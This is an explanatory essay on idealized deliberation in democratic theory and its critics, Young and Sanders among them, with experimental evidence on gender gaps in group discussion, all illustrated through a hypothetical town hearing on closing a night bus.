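# Idealized Deliberation and Its Critics: Oppression, Exclusion and Whose Voices Count

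## What is idealized deliberation, and what is it used to justify?

Deliberative democracy is a family of theories that tie the authority of a law or policy to public reasoning among the people who must live under it. A majority vote may still settle the matter, but on these theories the vote carries weight because of the discussion before it. Most of them start from idealized deliberation, which is discussion imagined under conditions that real discussion lacks, such as equal power, full information and participants who are moved only by reasons. Philosophers have used it to decide which laws are legitimate, to design institutions and to criticize actual debates. Iris Marion Young, Lynn Sanders and Charles Mills have objected, on different grounds, that such ideals favour people who are already well placed. Amartya Sen has objected that nobody needs a perfect benchmark to choose between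 real options.

In a hypothetical town, the council proposes to close the night bus. Most of its passengers are office cleaners travelling to and from their shifts. The council holds a public hearing at seven on a weekday evening, after which it will decide. Three officials bring figures on the cost per passenger. A dozen homeowners come, some because the bus runs under their bedroom windows and some because they would rather the town spent the money on something else. Two of the cleaners come on their way to work, but the rest have shifts to start or children to put to bed.

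### Counting preferences and giving reasons

The simplest way to settle the matter is to count. Everyone states a preference, the larger number wins, and nobody has to give reasons. The economist Joseph Schumpeter, who developed the most influential version of the theory of competitive elections, expected parties to win votes with the techniques that firms use to sell products. The contest then produces the "will of the people" that it was supposed to reflect. In their introduction to a journal issue on deliberative democracy, Fishkin and Mansbridge (2017) argue that this deeply undermines the idea that the people rule.

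On a deliberative view, as Peter describes it in *Deliberative Democracy*, public discussion has to come between forming a preference and voting on it. The homeowners have to tell the cleaners why the bus should go, in terms the cleaners could accept, and be ready to change their minds.

A vote also means something different after deliberation. The legal scholar Frank Michelman describes a vote after deliberation as a "pooling of judgments" and the result of strategic politics as "a vector sum in a field of forces", a distinction that Estlund examines at length in *Who's Afraid of Deliberative Democracy?* (1993). A homeowner who votes for closing the bus because she thinks it is right for the town could be mistaken about that, in a way that a homeowner who simply votes for a quieter street could not.

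Estlund thinks this contrast flatters the deliberative side, since no decent person would choose force over reason. But people who pursue their own ends still deliberate about means and cooperate when it serves those ends, which may include other people's welfare. He prefers a narrower distinction, in which people in strategic politics mainly pursue ends they already have, while in deliberative politics they are expected to judge moral and political questions. That seems fairer, and it allows that someone could prefer counting without being a cynic.

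### Cohen's ideal procedure

In *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, the American political philosopher Joshua Cohen (1989) argues that a decision is democratically legitimate if and only if it could be the object of a free and reasoned agreement among equals. He develops this idea into an ideal procedure with four conditions.

Deliberation is free when participants consider themselves bound only by its results and preconditions, so that no prior authority limits what they may consider. They must also treat having reached a decision as sufficient reason to comply with it. Deliberation is reasoned when participants have to state their reasons for whatever they propose, support or attack, and expect those reasons, rather than anyone's power, to determine the outcome.

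Participants in idealized deliberation are equal both formally and substantively. Formal equality means that the rules single nobody out. Anyone able to deliberate may add to the agenda, suggest a solution and argue for it, and everyone has an equal voice in the decision. Substantive equality means that the existing distribution of power and resources does not affect anyone's chance to contribute.

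Finally, the participants aim at consensus by looking for reasons that will persuade everyone committed to acting on the result. Cohen does not promise that they will find such reasons. If they fail, they vote under some form of majority rule. He still expects the result to differ from that of a vote among people who never looked for shared reasons.

These stipulations can change what people want. Cohen gives the example of someone who wants to be as rich as possible. That wish gives nobody else a reason to agree, so the person has to find a justification that does not mention it, and while looking for one may come to want only as much wealth as fellow citizens would find acceptable. At the bus hearing, a homeowner who hopes the house will sell for more once the bus has gone would need a different argument for closure.

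Cohen also considers subordination. He describes slaves who, seeing no way out, deliberately train themselves to want to be good slaves, and he denies that these desires are autonomous even though the slaves formed them by deliberating. A cleaner who asks the council for nothing, having learned to expect nothing, is a milder case. Cohen responds that institutions built on the ideal procedure neutralize relations of power and recognize everyone's capacity to deliberate. But he assumes equal power in the ideal procedure itself. He acknowledged this twenty years later, in a passage that Farrell (2009) quotes in *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power*, writing that inequalities in power are "stipulated away for the sake of presenting an idealized model" in both his own model and Habermas's.

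### Habermas's conditions of discourse

Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), the German philosopher and social theorist, used "discourse" as a technical term. People ordinarily rely on shared understandings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jürgen Habermas* explains that when one of these breaks down, people can switch to discourse, in which each tries to convince the others about the disputed claim by giving reasons.

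Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, names four features that matter most:

- Nobody who could make a relevant contribution may be excluded.
- All participants have an equal opportunity to contribute.
- Participants must mean what they say.
- No coercion, external or internal, affects anyone's "yes" or "no", so that only the better reasons do.

Habermas claims that anyone who argues seriously already presupposes these conditions. If the officials announced that they had convinced the cleaners, but had actually locked the door to keep them out, the announcement would be absurd as well as unkind. He adds that the conditions govern the exchange of arguments and do not by themselves create moral duties outside it.

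Two principles accompany these conditions. Under the discourse principle, (D), a norm can claim validity only if everyone concerned could accept it as a participant in such a discussion. Under the principle of universalization, (U), participants consider whether all concerned could jointly and freely accept the foreseeable consequences of everybody's following the norm for each person's interests and values. Habermas included values (strictly, "value-orientations") to keep the self-understanding of particular people or groups from being marginalized.

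Habermas had a related complaint against Immanuel Kant, whose test of moral rules each person could run alone by imagining everybody else's position. Habermas thought this works only if people's lives are much alike. A homeowner who has never finished work at four in the morning, for example, may misjudge what others need the bus for. When people's lives differ, each person has to test the rule from their own understanding of the world, and others have to hear the result.

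### Rawls's original position

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls set aside differences between people by imagining parties who choose principles of justice for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be in that society. As Estlund (2003) summarises it in *The Democracy/Contractualism Analogy*, the veil hides their identity, interests, gender and view of the good. Each party then tries to secure the best terms for himself or herself, without paying attention to the others.

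Ignorance of their own positions makes the parties behind the veil fair, because someone who might turn out to be a homeowner or a cleaner has a selfish reason to take care of both. It also leaves them very little to discuss, since they all have the same information and the same reason to be cautious, and one person could do the thinking for all of them. Cohen's and Habermas's participants, by contrast, know who they are. Cohen relies instead on their commitment to finding reasons that others can accept, and Habermas on the presuppositions of argument. When later writers object to "the ideal", it matters which of these they mean, because an objection to the veil may not apply to a theory that lets cleaners speak as cleaners.

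### Actual and hypothetical agreement

Actual agreement is what people have accepted, while hypothetical agreement is what they would accept under stated conditions. If the two cleaners leave the hearing content with a subsidised taxi in place of the bus, that is actual agreement, at least for the two of them. If an official concludes that all the cleaners would accept the taxi, given full information and a fair discussion, that is a claim about hypothetical agreement, and it could be true even if no cleaner has heard of the plan.

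The standard formulas allow for possible as well as actual agreement. Cohen wrote of what *could* be the object of agreement. *Jürgen Habermas* gives an earlier version of Habermas's principle (D), which covers norms that "meet (or could meet)" with everyone's approval. If approval must be actual, and given in a discussion that satisfies all the conditions, probably no norm has ever passed. If possible approval is enough, somebody has to work out what absent people would have said.

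Neither philosopher thought that working out the result of a deliberation could replace holding one. Cohen allows participants to reject a proposal that nobody has defended with acceptable reasons, even if somebody could have. Lafont, in *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?*, explains that even an accurate guess would not be enough, because the ideal of self-rule requires both that laws be good for the governed and that the governed decide what is good for them. The official's taxi plan might serve the cleaners in every respect, but they would still not have decided on it themselves.

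Some real institutions combine actual and hypothetical deliberation. In a Deliberative Poll, organizers survey a random sample of citizens at recruitment, give them balanced briefing materials and a weekend of moderated discussion with experts available, and survey them again at the end. As Fishkin and Mansbridge describe the rationale, if the sample is representative and the conditions are good, its final views should show what the whole population would think under similar conditions. The agreement or disagreement that participants actually reach is therefore hypothetical for everyone else.

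The same essay reports Cristina Lafont's objection to giving such bodies the power to decide. Large samples usually end with a majority and a minority, and a citizen who was not there cannot tell which side she would have ended up on, so it is unclear why the majority's view should bind her. Fishkin and Mansbridge reply that people who believe in democracy already accept the decisions of majorities that did not deliberate, and might take a majority that did at least as seriously. This is a reasonable reply, but it relies on a majority vote in which the absent citizen did not take part, and no longer on the claim that she would have agreed.

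### A test, a target and a critical standard

People put idealized deliberation to at least three uses, and an argument against one of them may leave the others alone.

Idealized deliberation can serve as a test of legitimacy. A decision passes if free and equal people would agree to it. Whether closing the bus route is legitimate then depends on a claim about hypothetical agreement, and anyone who applies the test needs some way of knowing what the cleaners would say.

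Idealized deliberation can also serve as a target for institutions to approximate. Cohen stresses this use, presenting his procedure as a model for institutions to imitate as far as possible and contrasting it with an initial situation in which people choose principles. He took the idea from Rawls, who wanted political institutions to reflect the fair representation of the original position, and therefore supported public funding for political parties and limits on private political spending. For the bus hearing, this target would be a reason to choose a time that suits shift workers, or to pay those who lose wages by attending.

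Estlund argues that a real procedure does not necessarily produce fairer results as it comes closer to the ideal. His example is a famine that a country could easily avoid. In the imagined discussion, everyone affected is present with equal bargaining power, and any one person can defeat a proposal by reasonably rejecting it. Participants can therefore safely press their own claims, within reason, and leave others to press theirs, because the starving will refuse any rule that lets them starve.

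If real voters had the same motives as the imagined participants, they would each press their own reasonable claims and leave famine victims to do likewise. Relief might then lose, because famine victims are rarely more than a few percent of a population and have no veto in an election. Real voters therefore have to ask what justice requires, a question the imagined participants never need to face. Estlund argues that democracies' resemblance to the ideal gives no reason to expect just decisions from them, though he does not deny that they might tend towards such decisions. The two cleaners at the hearing are in the same position as the famine victims, with far less at stake. An equal chance to speak would help them, but they would still need some of the homeowners to care about more than their own side of the argument.

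The third use is as a standard for criticising real discussion, as in Habermas's early history of the public sphere, published in 1962. In the coffee houses and salons of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, private people met to debate public affairs. In principle any literate person could join and rank did not count, but nearly all the participants were educated men with property. *Jürgen Habermas* reports that he regarded this public sphere as both an ideal and an ideology, and used its unfulfilled principles to criticise the mass democracies of his own day, where public relations had largely replaced argument. Critics answered that he had paid too little attention to how that public sphere depended on excluding workers and, above all, women.

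On a smaller scale, Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson similarly judge in *What Deliberative Democracy Means* that the American debate before the 2003 invasion of Iraq fell short of what deliberative democrats hope for, because the two sides distrusted each other's motives and the war cut the discussion off. They also find it remarkable that the government kept trying to justify its decision at all.

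Criticism of this sort requires much less knowledge than the test of legitimacy does. We can see that a seven o'clock hearing kept most of the cleaners away without knowing what the town would have agreed to under perfect conditions. But someone still has to decide which conditions belong on the list, and a list that leaves out an important condition will make a bad discussion look good.

### Ideal and non-ideal theory

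Rawls also named a broader distinction, between ideal and non-ideal theory. Ideal theorists work out what justice requires assuming that people comply with its demands and conditions are favourable. Non-ideal theorists start from actual injustice and partial compliance. In the town's case, an ideal theorist might ask what transport a just community would provide and how its members would decide on it. A non-ideal theorist would ask what the officials, or the two cleaners, ought to do on the night of the hearing, given that the council is short of money and most of the passengers cannot attend.

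Idealized deliberation usually belongs to ideal theory, but it can also be applied to actual injustices. For example, a mediator could ask what the cleaners and homeowners would accept after a fair discussion of compensation for a bus service that the council has wrongly cut.

Ideal theorists generally think the ideal has to come first because it gives everyone else something to aim at. Cohen applies this view to power in the passage Farrell quotes. He grants that parties may need a rough balance of power before they will listen to reason, but he treats this only as a condition for pursuing the ideal sensibly, one that hardly makes the ideal less attractive. Much of his critics' disagreement is over whether the ideal can be separated so neatly from its application.

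Some proposals for AI use the same standard. They would have a system aim for what the people affected would agree to if they discussed the matter better than they have. In others, AI agents play the participants, so none of the people affected speak in the discussion.

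## Do the norms of reasoned argument favour people who are already heard?

The conditions that Cohen and Habermas set for discussion rule out threats, bribes and exclusion. They do not obviously rule out a meeting in which everyone may speak but the audience takes some speakers much more seriously than others. Suppose one of the two cleaners speaks at the bus hearing without notes. She apologises for taking up people's time, describes walking home along the ring road at four in the morning, and gets angry halfway through. Nobody stops her from speaking, but the chair then thanks her and goes back to the cost per passenger without anyone responding to what she said.

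Iris Marion Young and Lynn Sanders, two American political theorists, argued in the 1990s that the norms of deliberation, and not only bad chairing, encourage this. Feminists had raised a similar worry earlier. According to The American Prospect (1990), they recognized that a dominant group can silence or ignore voices it does not wish to hear. Young and Sanders are among the "difference democrats", theorists who hold that democratic discussion must make room for group differences in experience and ways of speaking.

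### Young's argument from cultural power

Young made her case in "Communication and the Other", an essay of 1996 that also appeared in Spanish as *La democracia y “el otro”* (2015). She was not hostile to deliberation. She thought it better for citizens to settle policy by hearing and criticising reasons than for the most powerful interests to win, and she wanted democracies to create more opportunities for it. Her complaint was about what deliberative theorists counted as discussion. In steps, the argument runs:

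1. Deliberative theorists tend to assume that people can speak as equals once economic and political power no longer affects the discussion.
2. But social power also works through people's sense of whether they are entitled to speak, and through the respect that listeners give to some styles of speech and withhold from others.
3. The norms of deliberation favour speech that is assertive, general, formal and dispassionate.
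4. These styles are more common among educated, middle-class white men than among other people.
5. So participants with the same formal rights, in a room free of threats and bribes, still do not get an equal hearing.

Cohen asks for more than formal rights, but it is unclear whether his substantive equality covers differences in confidence or accent. Deveaux argues that people readily carry relations of subordination from their private and social lives into deliberation. A cleaner who has spent nine years emptying officials' bins and keeping quiet while they talked will not forget it just because the chair invites comments from the floor.

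Young traces the norms of deliberation to scientific debate, parliaments and courts, which were elite institutions run by men. In a court or a parliament each side is trying to win, so someone who gives in to the better argument may only have run out of replies. This favours people who enjoy a contest and disadvantages those who speak tentatively, to explore a question or to conciliate. Young thinks that Habermas shares this picture of argument as competition. The passage she cites supports that reading less than she suggests, because in it he describes rivals whose wish to win ends up serving a joint search for agreement. Elite origins also do not show that a norm is biased now, since courts also gave us the rule that both sides must have a hearing.

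The charge of bias therefore depends mostly on the claim that different social groups tend to speak in different ways. Young cites research on juries, legislatures and public meetings in which men spoke more than women, and women more often asked questions or gave information. She also cites Anthony Cortese, who argued that the model of moral reasoning behind Habermas's theory ranks Chicano ways of reasoning low, and Charles Henry, who found African Americans more likely than white Americans to combine anger with argument. These claims describe tendencies in one country several decades ago.

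The conclusion also needs an unlisted premise, that a person's style is a poor guide to the merit of what they say. Without it, a defender could reply that the favoured styles win because they are better. Young makes a good case for this premise where calmness is concerned. She argues that people wrongly equate objectivity with the absence of emotion, so that anger or grief discredits the claim it accompanies. The cleaner's anger has no bearing on whether the ring road is dangerous, and the homeowners may be calm only because they have less to lose. Chambers (2007), in *Public Reason that Speaks to People*, adds from Young's later work that speakers often claim to be dispassionate as a tactic for passing off their own interests as neutral. Assertiveness is also poor evidence of merit, since people can be confident and wrong.

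The norms of order and generality are harder to dismiss. If a speaker moves step by step from premises to a conclusion, listeners can find the step they reject. If she states a principle, they can ask whether she would accept it when it went against her. These norms may still disadvantage people with less schooling, but they are of some use to everybody, including them. Young can accept this because she considers argument a necessary part of public discussion, though she objects to making it the only part.

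### Can the ideal simply add a condition?

A defender of idealized deliberation can reply that the fault lies with the audience, not the ideal. If the audience discounts the cleaner because she is angry, it is breaking the rules, which let only reasons count.

This is true, but the ideal then has to include an account of an equal hearing. It could stipulate that everyone is equally fluent in the same way of speaking. Young answers that this would hold only if the theorist also removed people's cultural differences and social positions, which are what the other participants most need to hear about. If a cleaner talked like an official because she had lived like one, she would have nothing new to tell the council about the ring road.

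Habermas requires speakers to make themselves comprehensible. In *Language, Power, and Persuasion*, Margaret Kohn argues that the standards for judging comprehensibility already favour some skills over others. Drawing on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, she treats command of language as a kind of capital that elites hold in disproportionate amounts. Conventions of politeness, a confrontational manner or a habit of telling personal stories can count against a speaker, however much goodwill the other participants have. On this view, even a discussion that met all of Habermas's conditions would be biased.

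Kohn's own material suggests a milder conclusion. She borrows from the Russian theorist Mikhail Bakhtin the idea of a speech genre, a set of conventions suited to a particular setting, such as a military command or a business letter. A person can be fluent in academic debate and helpless in social conversation. This supports the claim that no way of speaking is neutral, but it also suggests that people learn these conventions by practice, and that listeners could learn some too. A council that has heard from night workers every month for a year probably understands them better than one that has never heard from them.

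### External and internal exclusion

In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Young distinguished two kinds of exclusion. External exclusion keeps people out of the discussion or the decision. Holding the bus hearing at seven in the evening, for example, excludes most of the cleaners. Internal exclusion happens when people are present but the others do not take what they say seriously, as when the chair thanks a cleaner and changes the subject.

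Chambers notes that deliberative theorists had already said a good deal about external exclusion, and that much of their theory provides a standard for exposing it. She describes internal exclusion as their blind spot and credits Young with changing the theory by pointing it out. She thinks they wrongly assumed that having good reasons goes with a particular way of speaking. Many Enlightenment writers had made the same mistake. Immanuel Kant, for example, called rhetoric an art of deceiving people by means of a beautiful illusion.

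The two kinds of exclusion call for different remedies. To reduce external exclusion, the council could move its meeting, pay for childcare and then count how many cleaners came. An attendance sheet doesn't show internal exclusion, and one with two cleaners on it may even help the council, which can now say that it has consulted the passengers. Kadlec and Friedman (2007) write of "a façade of pseudo-participation" when they set out the worries of Young and Sanders in *Deliberative Democracy and the Problem of Power*.

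Internal exclusion is different from failing to persuade people. Suppose the council asks the cleaner questions, checks her account of the ring road, explains why it still thinks the money should go elsewhere, and closes the route. She has lost an argument, but she has not been internally excluded. To tell the two apart, we have to look beyond how long she spoke to uptake, meaning how far the others consider what a person says or prefers.

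### Starting from what everyone shares

Young also objected to the place of unity in deliberative theory. Some theorists think deliberation starts from shared understandings. Michael Walzer held that effective social critics appeal to values their community already has, and Habermas, as Young reads him, sometimes writes as if discourse restores a consensus that has broken down. Others, such as Benjamin Barber, treat unity as the goal, with participants starting from different interests and leaving them behind as they look for the common good.

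Young doubts that plural societies share enough to settle their serious conflicts. Even where they do, people who appeal only to what they have in common never have to revise their views, since they see themselves reflected in one another. If the common good is instead a goal, and some groups are better placed than others, those groups are likely to define it and then ask everyone else to put their complaints aside for its sake. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of her 2000 book, Young remarks that workers' or poor people's claims to higher wages too often appear as "special interests". The same could easily happen at the bus hearing, where a balanced budget sounds like everybody's concern and a night bus sounds like the cleaners'. Yet an interest in a quieter street is hardly more general than an interest in getting home.

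Her own account requires less unity. People must live close enough together and depend on one another enough that they cannot avoid shared problems, and they must show each other formal equal respect and agree on fair procedures. She treats their differences as a resource. A homeowner who listens to the cleaner may discover that his view of the bus is partial. Because the cleaner can challenge him, he has to turn "I want a quieter street" into a claim about what is fair. Both also learn something neither knew about what closing the route would do.

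In Young's view, a claim about fairness does not have to be a claim about everyone's interest. The cleaners may argue that the town owes its night workers a safe way home, even if nobody else uses it.

In the same chapter she answers critics who think this kind of politics destroys public discussion. The political theorist Jean Elshtain complained that feminists, gay rights activists and recent African American movements had reduced politics to self-interested demands for recognition and redress. The socialists Todd Gitlin and David Harvey thought such movements divided people who should unite against corporate power. Young grants that some activists speak as if all members of their group shared one essential identity. But she argues that the movements' main demands have been appeals to justice, addressed to a wider public that ought to accept them.

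This is convincing, but it brings her close to Cohen, whose participants look for reasons that the others can accept. "The town owes night workers a safe way home" could be such a reason. Her objection to unity is therefore stronger against Walzer and Barber than against Cohen. Against him, she is left with the practical worry that people told to seek consensus will treat any claim on behalf of one group as a refusal to cooperate.

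### Sanders's argument against deliberation

"Opposing deliberation seems irrational", Sanders (1997) concedes at the start of "Against Deliberation", because being committed to it means being committed to offering our fellow citizens reasons. She opposes it nonetheless, at least as a standard for democracy, and she puts more weight than Young on the prejudices of listeners:

1. Deliberation is democratic only if the participants respect one another enough to consider what each of them says.
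2. Where race, gender and class place some people above others, listeners think some speakers worth hearing whatever they say, and disregard others whatever they say.
3. Listeners do not put this prejudice forward as an argument, so nobody can refute it with a better argument.
4. Appeals to calm, moderation and common concerns make things worse, because they discredit angry or particular complaints, and disadvantaged people have more cause to make those.
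5. So treating deliberation as the mark of democratic practice works against people who are already disadvantaged, and does so on grounds that sound democratic.

Some advocates of deliberation hope that it will create mutual respect. Sanders thinks people must respect one another before they deliberate, but she warns that this belief can mislead us. If we are sure that people cannot deliberate without respecting one another, we may conclude that they do whenever they appear to be deliberating. For example, we might take the orderliness of a bus hearing as proof that it was fair.

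Sanders's most distinctive claim is that argument cannot correct prejudice. In a passage that Peter Levine quotes on his blog, she writes that "one cannot counter a pernicious group dynamic with a good reason". In another, quoted by Kadlec and Friedman, she suggests that even the people whose views are disregarded may fail to notice. If Young is right, a course in public speaking would help the cleaner, though it is unfair that she should need one, whereas if Sanders is right, the audience might still ignore her. Sanders therefore expects little from better rules of argument, or from the time, money and education that would make people better deliberators.

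"Cannot" is too strong here, because participants can discuss the prejudice itself. Somebody at the hearing could point out that the chair has answered every homeowner and neither of the cleaners, and the chair might be embarrassed into doing better. But the remark would probably work best if a homeowner made it, as Sanders would more or less predict.

Kadlec and Friedman, who have organised public deliberations themselves, object that both critics treat power as all-encompassing and underrate ordinary citizens' ability to confront it. They think organisers can remove many of the obstacles by paying proper attention to how a deliberation is run. Much depends on who controls it, because a body with a stake in the result can restrict who comes, what they discuss and how. For instance, a council that has already budgeted for the closure should not run the hearing.

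That advice is sensible, and Sanders has no good reason to reject it. But independent control mainly remedies external exclusion. Its effect on what listeners privately think of a speaker is much less certain, and the evidence Kadlec and Friedman offer for it is largely their own practical experience.

### Testimony

Sanders proposes testimony as an alternative, in which people who usually go unheard describe their own perspective in whatever manner suits them. They need not be calm, address a problem that everyone shares or suggest a solution. The people who usually dominate have to learn to listen, whether or not the speaker argues well.

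Young cites Sanders and agrees that telling stories tends to be more egalitarian than ordinary deliberation, because everyone has a story and can tell it with equal authority. But Young keeps argument and adds narrative, greeting and rhetoric to it, calling the result "communicative democracy". Her participants still aim to solve collective problems together and must present their demands as just. Sanders describes deliberation as a request for talk that is "rational, contained, and oriented to a shared problem", and doubts that democrats should ask for it at all while such inequalities persist.

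Under Young's approach, the town would hold a better hearing, in which the chair would welcome the cleaners, treat their accounts of the journey home as evidence and ask the officials to respond to them. Under Sanders's approach, the council might begin with one or more evenings when night workers talked about their lives and officials listened, without anyone asking the workers how they would fund the bus.

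Putting testimony first raises two difficulties. First, testimony needs listeners just as argument does, and it is hard to see why people who disregard a cleaner's reasons would attend to her story. Later philosophers have developed a theory of this kind of prejudice about credibility. Sanders can fairly reply that testimony at least removes one excuse for ignoring the cleaner, that she argued badly. Second, the council still has to decide about the bus, and testimony alone does not settle how. Young's proposal is more useful at that stage. It is also easier for deliberative democrats to absorb, and Chambers, who is one, could welcome nearly all of it.

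### Does the argument stereotype the people it defends?

In the 1996 essay, Young writes that white middle-class men tend to speak in a controlled way with few gestures, while women and racial minorities tend to value emotional expression, figurative language and variation in tone. Young approves of these latter styles, but the description is uncomfortably close to what people used to say to keep women and Black people out of politics. It also misdescribes many individuals, and acting on it could do harm. For example, a well-meaning chair might ask the officials for their analysis and the cleaners for their feelings, even though one of the cleaners has worked out that the council's passenger count left out the four o'clock bus.

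Young's later chapter contains most of a reply, although it is about political identity and not styles of speech. She argues that social groups are defined by how their members stand in relation to other people, including relations of power and privilege, and not by a set of essential attributes that the members share. She also warns that attempts to define a common identity tend to treat some members' experience as normal and to silence the rest. Applied to speech, this suggests that people hedge and apologise because of their position and may not do it everywhere, so the cleaner who apologises to the council may be brisk when she chairs her union branch.

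A more thorough repair would drop the claim about group styles. The argument still works without it if there is a prestigious way of speaking, if school and work give some people much more practice in it, and if audiences take it as a sign of good judgement. Kohn makes this kind of point about the unequal distribution of linguistic skill. The bias may then disadvantage a homeowner who left school at fifteen but not a cleaner with a law degree. This version seems more accurate than Young's generalisation, but it does not explain why an audience might respond differently to the same words from two people. For that we need something like Sanders's argument.

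### People who argued well and still waited

Excluded people have often been very good at the styles of argument said to exclude them. The campaigners who met at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848 modelled their demands for women's rights on the Declaration of Independence, stating general principles first and then listing grievances. Their example counts against the idea that formal argument belongs to white men, and shows that a general principle can be useful to people its authors did not have in mind.

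The amendment that barred American states from denying women the vote came only in 1920, for many reasons other than a lack of well-constructed arguments. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and become one of the most celebrated speakers in the country, told an audience in 1852 that "scorching irony, not convincing argument, is needed". He had just gone through several arguments he said he should not have to make, including that a slave is a human being. Douglass could plainly reason in public, but he complained that demanding more arguments had become a way to put off the conclusion.

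Beauvais (2015), in *Stereotyping Discourse and Speaker Status*, gives a later, much less serious example. In 1992 Hillary Clinton was a prominent lawyer whose husband was running for president, and someone suggested that the two roles conflicted. She replied that she could have "stayed home and baked cookies" but had chosen to pursue her profession. According to Beauvais, she meant that the stereotype of the political wife was out of date, but her listeners took the remark as a slight. We cannot tell from a single, fairly sharp retort how much the stereotype affected its reception. Still, Clinton was highly educated and practised in argument, so if she was misheard, Young's account of style does not explain it very well.

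### Do demands for reasons protect the weak?

Levine defends deliberation differently. He takes Sanders's concerns seriously, and reports that he and Rose Marie Nierras found many activists from the Global South who felt them acutely. But he points out that never having to give reasons is also a privilege, one an autocrat exercises by saying "Because I said so." He describes Donald Trump as completely unwilling to give or hear reasons, while Trump's opponents both demand and offer them. Levine thinks there is a long tradition of people demanding reasons from authoritarian elites who try to avoid giving them. Deliberation seems to support equality when one has that tradition in mind, but seems more like a threat to equality when one is thinking about American juries.

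The point applies even when leaders do not argue in good faith. Gutmann and Thompson observe in *What Deliberative Democracy Means* that most nations, including most democracies, leave decisions about war largely to their chief executives. Yet the Bush administration offered the public reasons for invading Iraq. Once a government gives reasons, people with very little power can check them and object when they turn out to be false.

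Young could agree with nearly all of this, since she valued deliberation for putting reason above power. The disagreement shrinks further if we distinguish a duty to give reasons from a test people must pass before others will listen. The council should have to explain to the cleaners, in terms they could accept, why it is cutting their bus, but that does not mean the cleaners must produce a well-ordered argument before the council pays attention. This rule would put most of the burden on whoever has the power to decide. But it would not guarantee that officials consider what the cleaners say, since they can explain a decision fully and courteously without doing so.

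## Who speaks and who is heeded in real deliberating groups?

Much of the dispute over Young's and Sanders's arguments depends on factual questions, such as how often groups let people speak without considering what they say. Political scientists have tried to answer these questions by recording discussions and counting what happens in them. Voice, meaning how much and when a person speaks, is fairly easy to count. Uptake, meaning whether others consider what the person says, is harder to measure because nobody can observe it directly, so researchers use substitutes such as whom members name as influential, how they interrupt one another, or how often they mention somebody's preference.

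### Women and men in groups of five

In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) assigned 470 people to 94 groups of five at two sites in the United States. They randomly varied the number of women in each group, from none to five, and whether the group had to decide by majority or unanimously.

Each group had to choose the most just way of redistributing money that its members would earn later. The options ran from letting everyone keep their earnings, through various guaranteed minimums, to equal shares. Participants did not yet know that the work would be correcting spelling, so they could not tell whether they would end up rich or poor. The researchers took this procedure from earlier experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, who meant it to imitate Rawls's veil of ignorance. Participants could still see who was a woman, however.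 The groups talked for about 25 minutes on average, without a moderator, and the researchers recorded each person on a separate audio track.

With equal participation, each person would take 20% of the time. These were the average shares in the mixed groups:

| Women in the group | Unanimity: each man | Unanimity: each woman | Majority rule: each man | Majority rule: each woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
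| 1 | 20.5% | 17.9% | 21.8% | 13.0% |
| 2 | 21.6% | 17.6% | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| 3 | 24.0% | 17.3% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 28.9% | 17.8% | 18.3% | 20.4% |

The average man spoke more than the average woman in seven of these eight conditions, and the gap was statistically significant in five of them. A lone woman under majority rule spoke least. In a 25-minute discussion, she would speak for a little over three minutes, when an equal share would be five.

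Karpowitz and colleagues think decision rules create expectations about how to behave. If the group needs every vote, members have a reason to hear from everybody. Majority rule signals that conflict is acceptable and that some people's views may not count in the end, which discourages anyone already in a small minority.

They conclude that the gap disappears when few women deliberate under unanimity, or many under majority rule. The claim about majority rule fits the table well, but the claim about unanimity needs more care. Under unanimity, each woman took between 17% and 18% of the time whatever the mix, two or three points short of an equal share of 20%. When there is one woman, four men divide her missing time between them and the gap looks negligible. When there are four women, one man gets all of their missing time, so the gap is wider even though each woman speaks no less. Unanimity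 clearly helped the lone woman, whose share rose from 13% under majority rule to nearly 18%. In groups with two or three women, it raised each woman's share by about one percentage point.

After the discussion, each member privately named the most influential person in the group. Where women were the minority, a woman was named most often in 13% of groups under majority rule and 25% under unanimity. Where women were the majority, the figures were 73% and 53%. If sex made no difference, we would expect roughly 28% where women were the minority and 70% where they were the majority, ignoring ties. Under majority rule, a woman who was the only one in her group was never named most often.

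Speaking time seems to explain much of this. Karpowitz and colleagues estimate that 59% of the combined effect of rule and composition on influence ran through how much people talked. That estimate is less certain than their other findings, because the study did not randomly assign how much people talked, and the same thing may lead a person both to talk more and to impress others. They also tested whether women spoke less because they held different views on redistribution or because someone else had already made their point, and neither explained the gap.

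Each mixed condition had only six to ten groups, and the researchers tested only for a male advantage. The results for groups with three women under majority rule did not match the theory's prediction, perhaps because women needed a larger majority and perhaps by chance. All the participants were white and non-Hispanic, since the researchers did not have enough groups to study race as well. But the main pattern probably holds outside the laboratory. In *Democracy and Influence in Small Groups*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), Karpowitz and Mendelberg report nearly identical patterns in data from school boards around the country. When men outnumbered women on a board, women's share of the talking was much smaller than their share of the members.

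The practical advice is that if the town appointed a panel of four men and one woman to decide about the night bus, it should ask them for a unanimous decision. The SSRC essay warns that consensus takes longer and can favour the status quo. Here, this bias would suit the cleaners, since the bus is still running.

### Interruptions

Speaking time shows whether a woman got to speak but not how the others responded while she was speaking. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant (2014) coded the interruptions in recordings of the same 94 groups. They counted an interruption whenever two people's speech overlapped for at least half a second, provided the first had been speaking for a second and a half and the second carried on for at least a second. They classed an interruption as positive if it supported the speaker or completed her thought, and as negative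 if it disagreed, objected or changed the subject without acknowledging what she had said.

In one majority-rule group with two women, a man tells a woman to go ahead, saying he talks too much, then repeatedly interrupts her over the next half minute. The next speaker, another man, talks for nearly a minute without interruption.

In groups with few women that decided by majority rule, an estimated 70% or so of men's interruptions of women were negative, on average. In groups with many women under the same rule, the figure was below 20%. Requiring unanimity protected women when they were few, but adding more women under that rule made no further difference. Men's treatment of other men did not vary in this way, nor did women's treatment of men. Women in the minority under majority rule also received supportive interjections at only 40% of the rate that men in their groups did. Women who were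 treated this way lost influence, in their own view and in the view of the others.

This measure is closer to uptake than speaking time is, but it is still a proxy. People have to listen in order to disagree, and a participant who hears only murmurs of agreement may get less consideration than one who has to defend herself. A change of subject is a much clearer sign that nobody was listening, but the researchers counted it together with disagreement.

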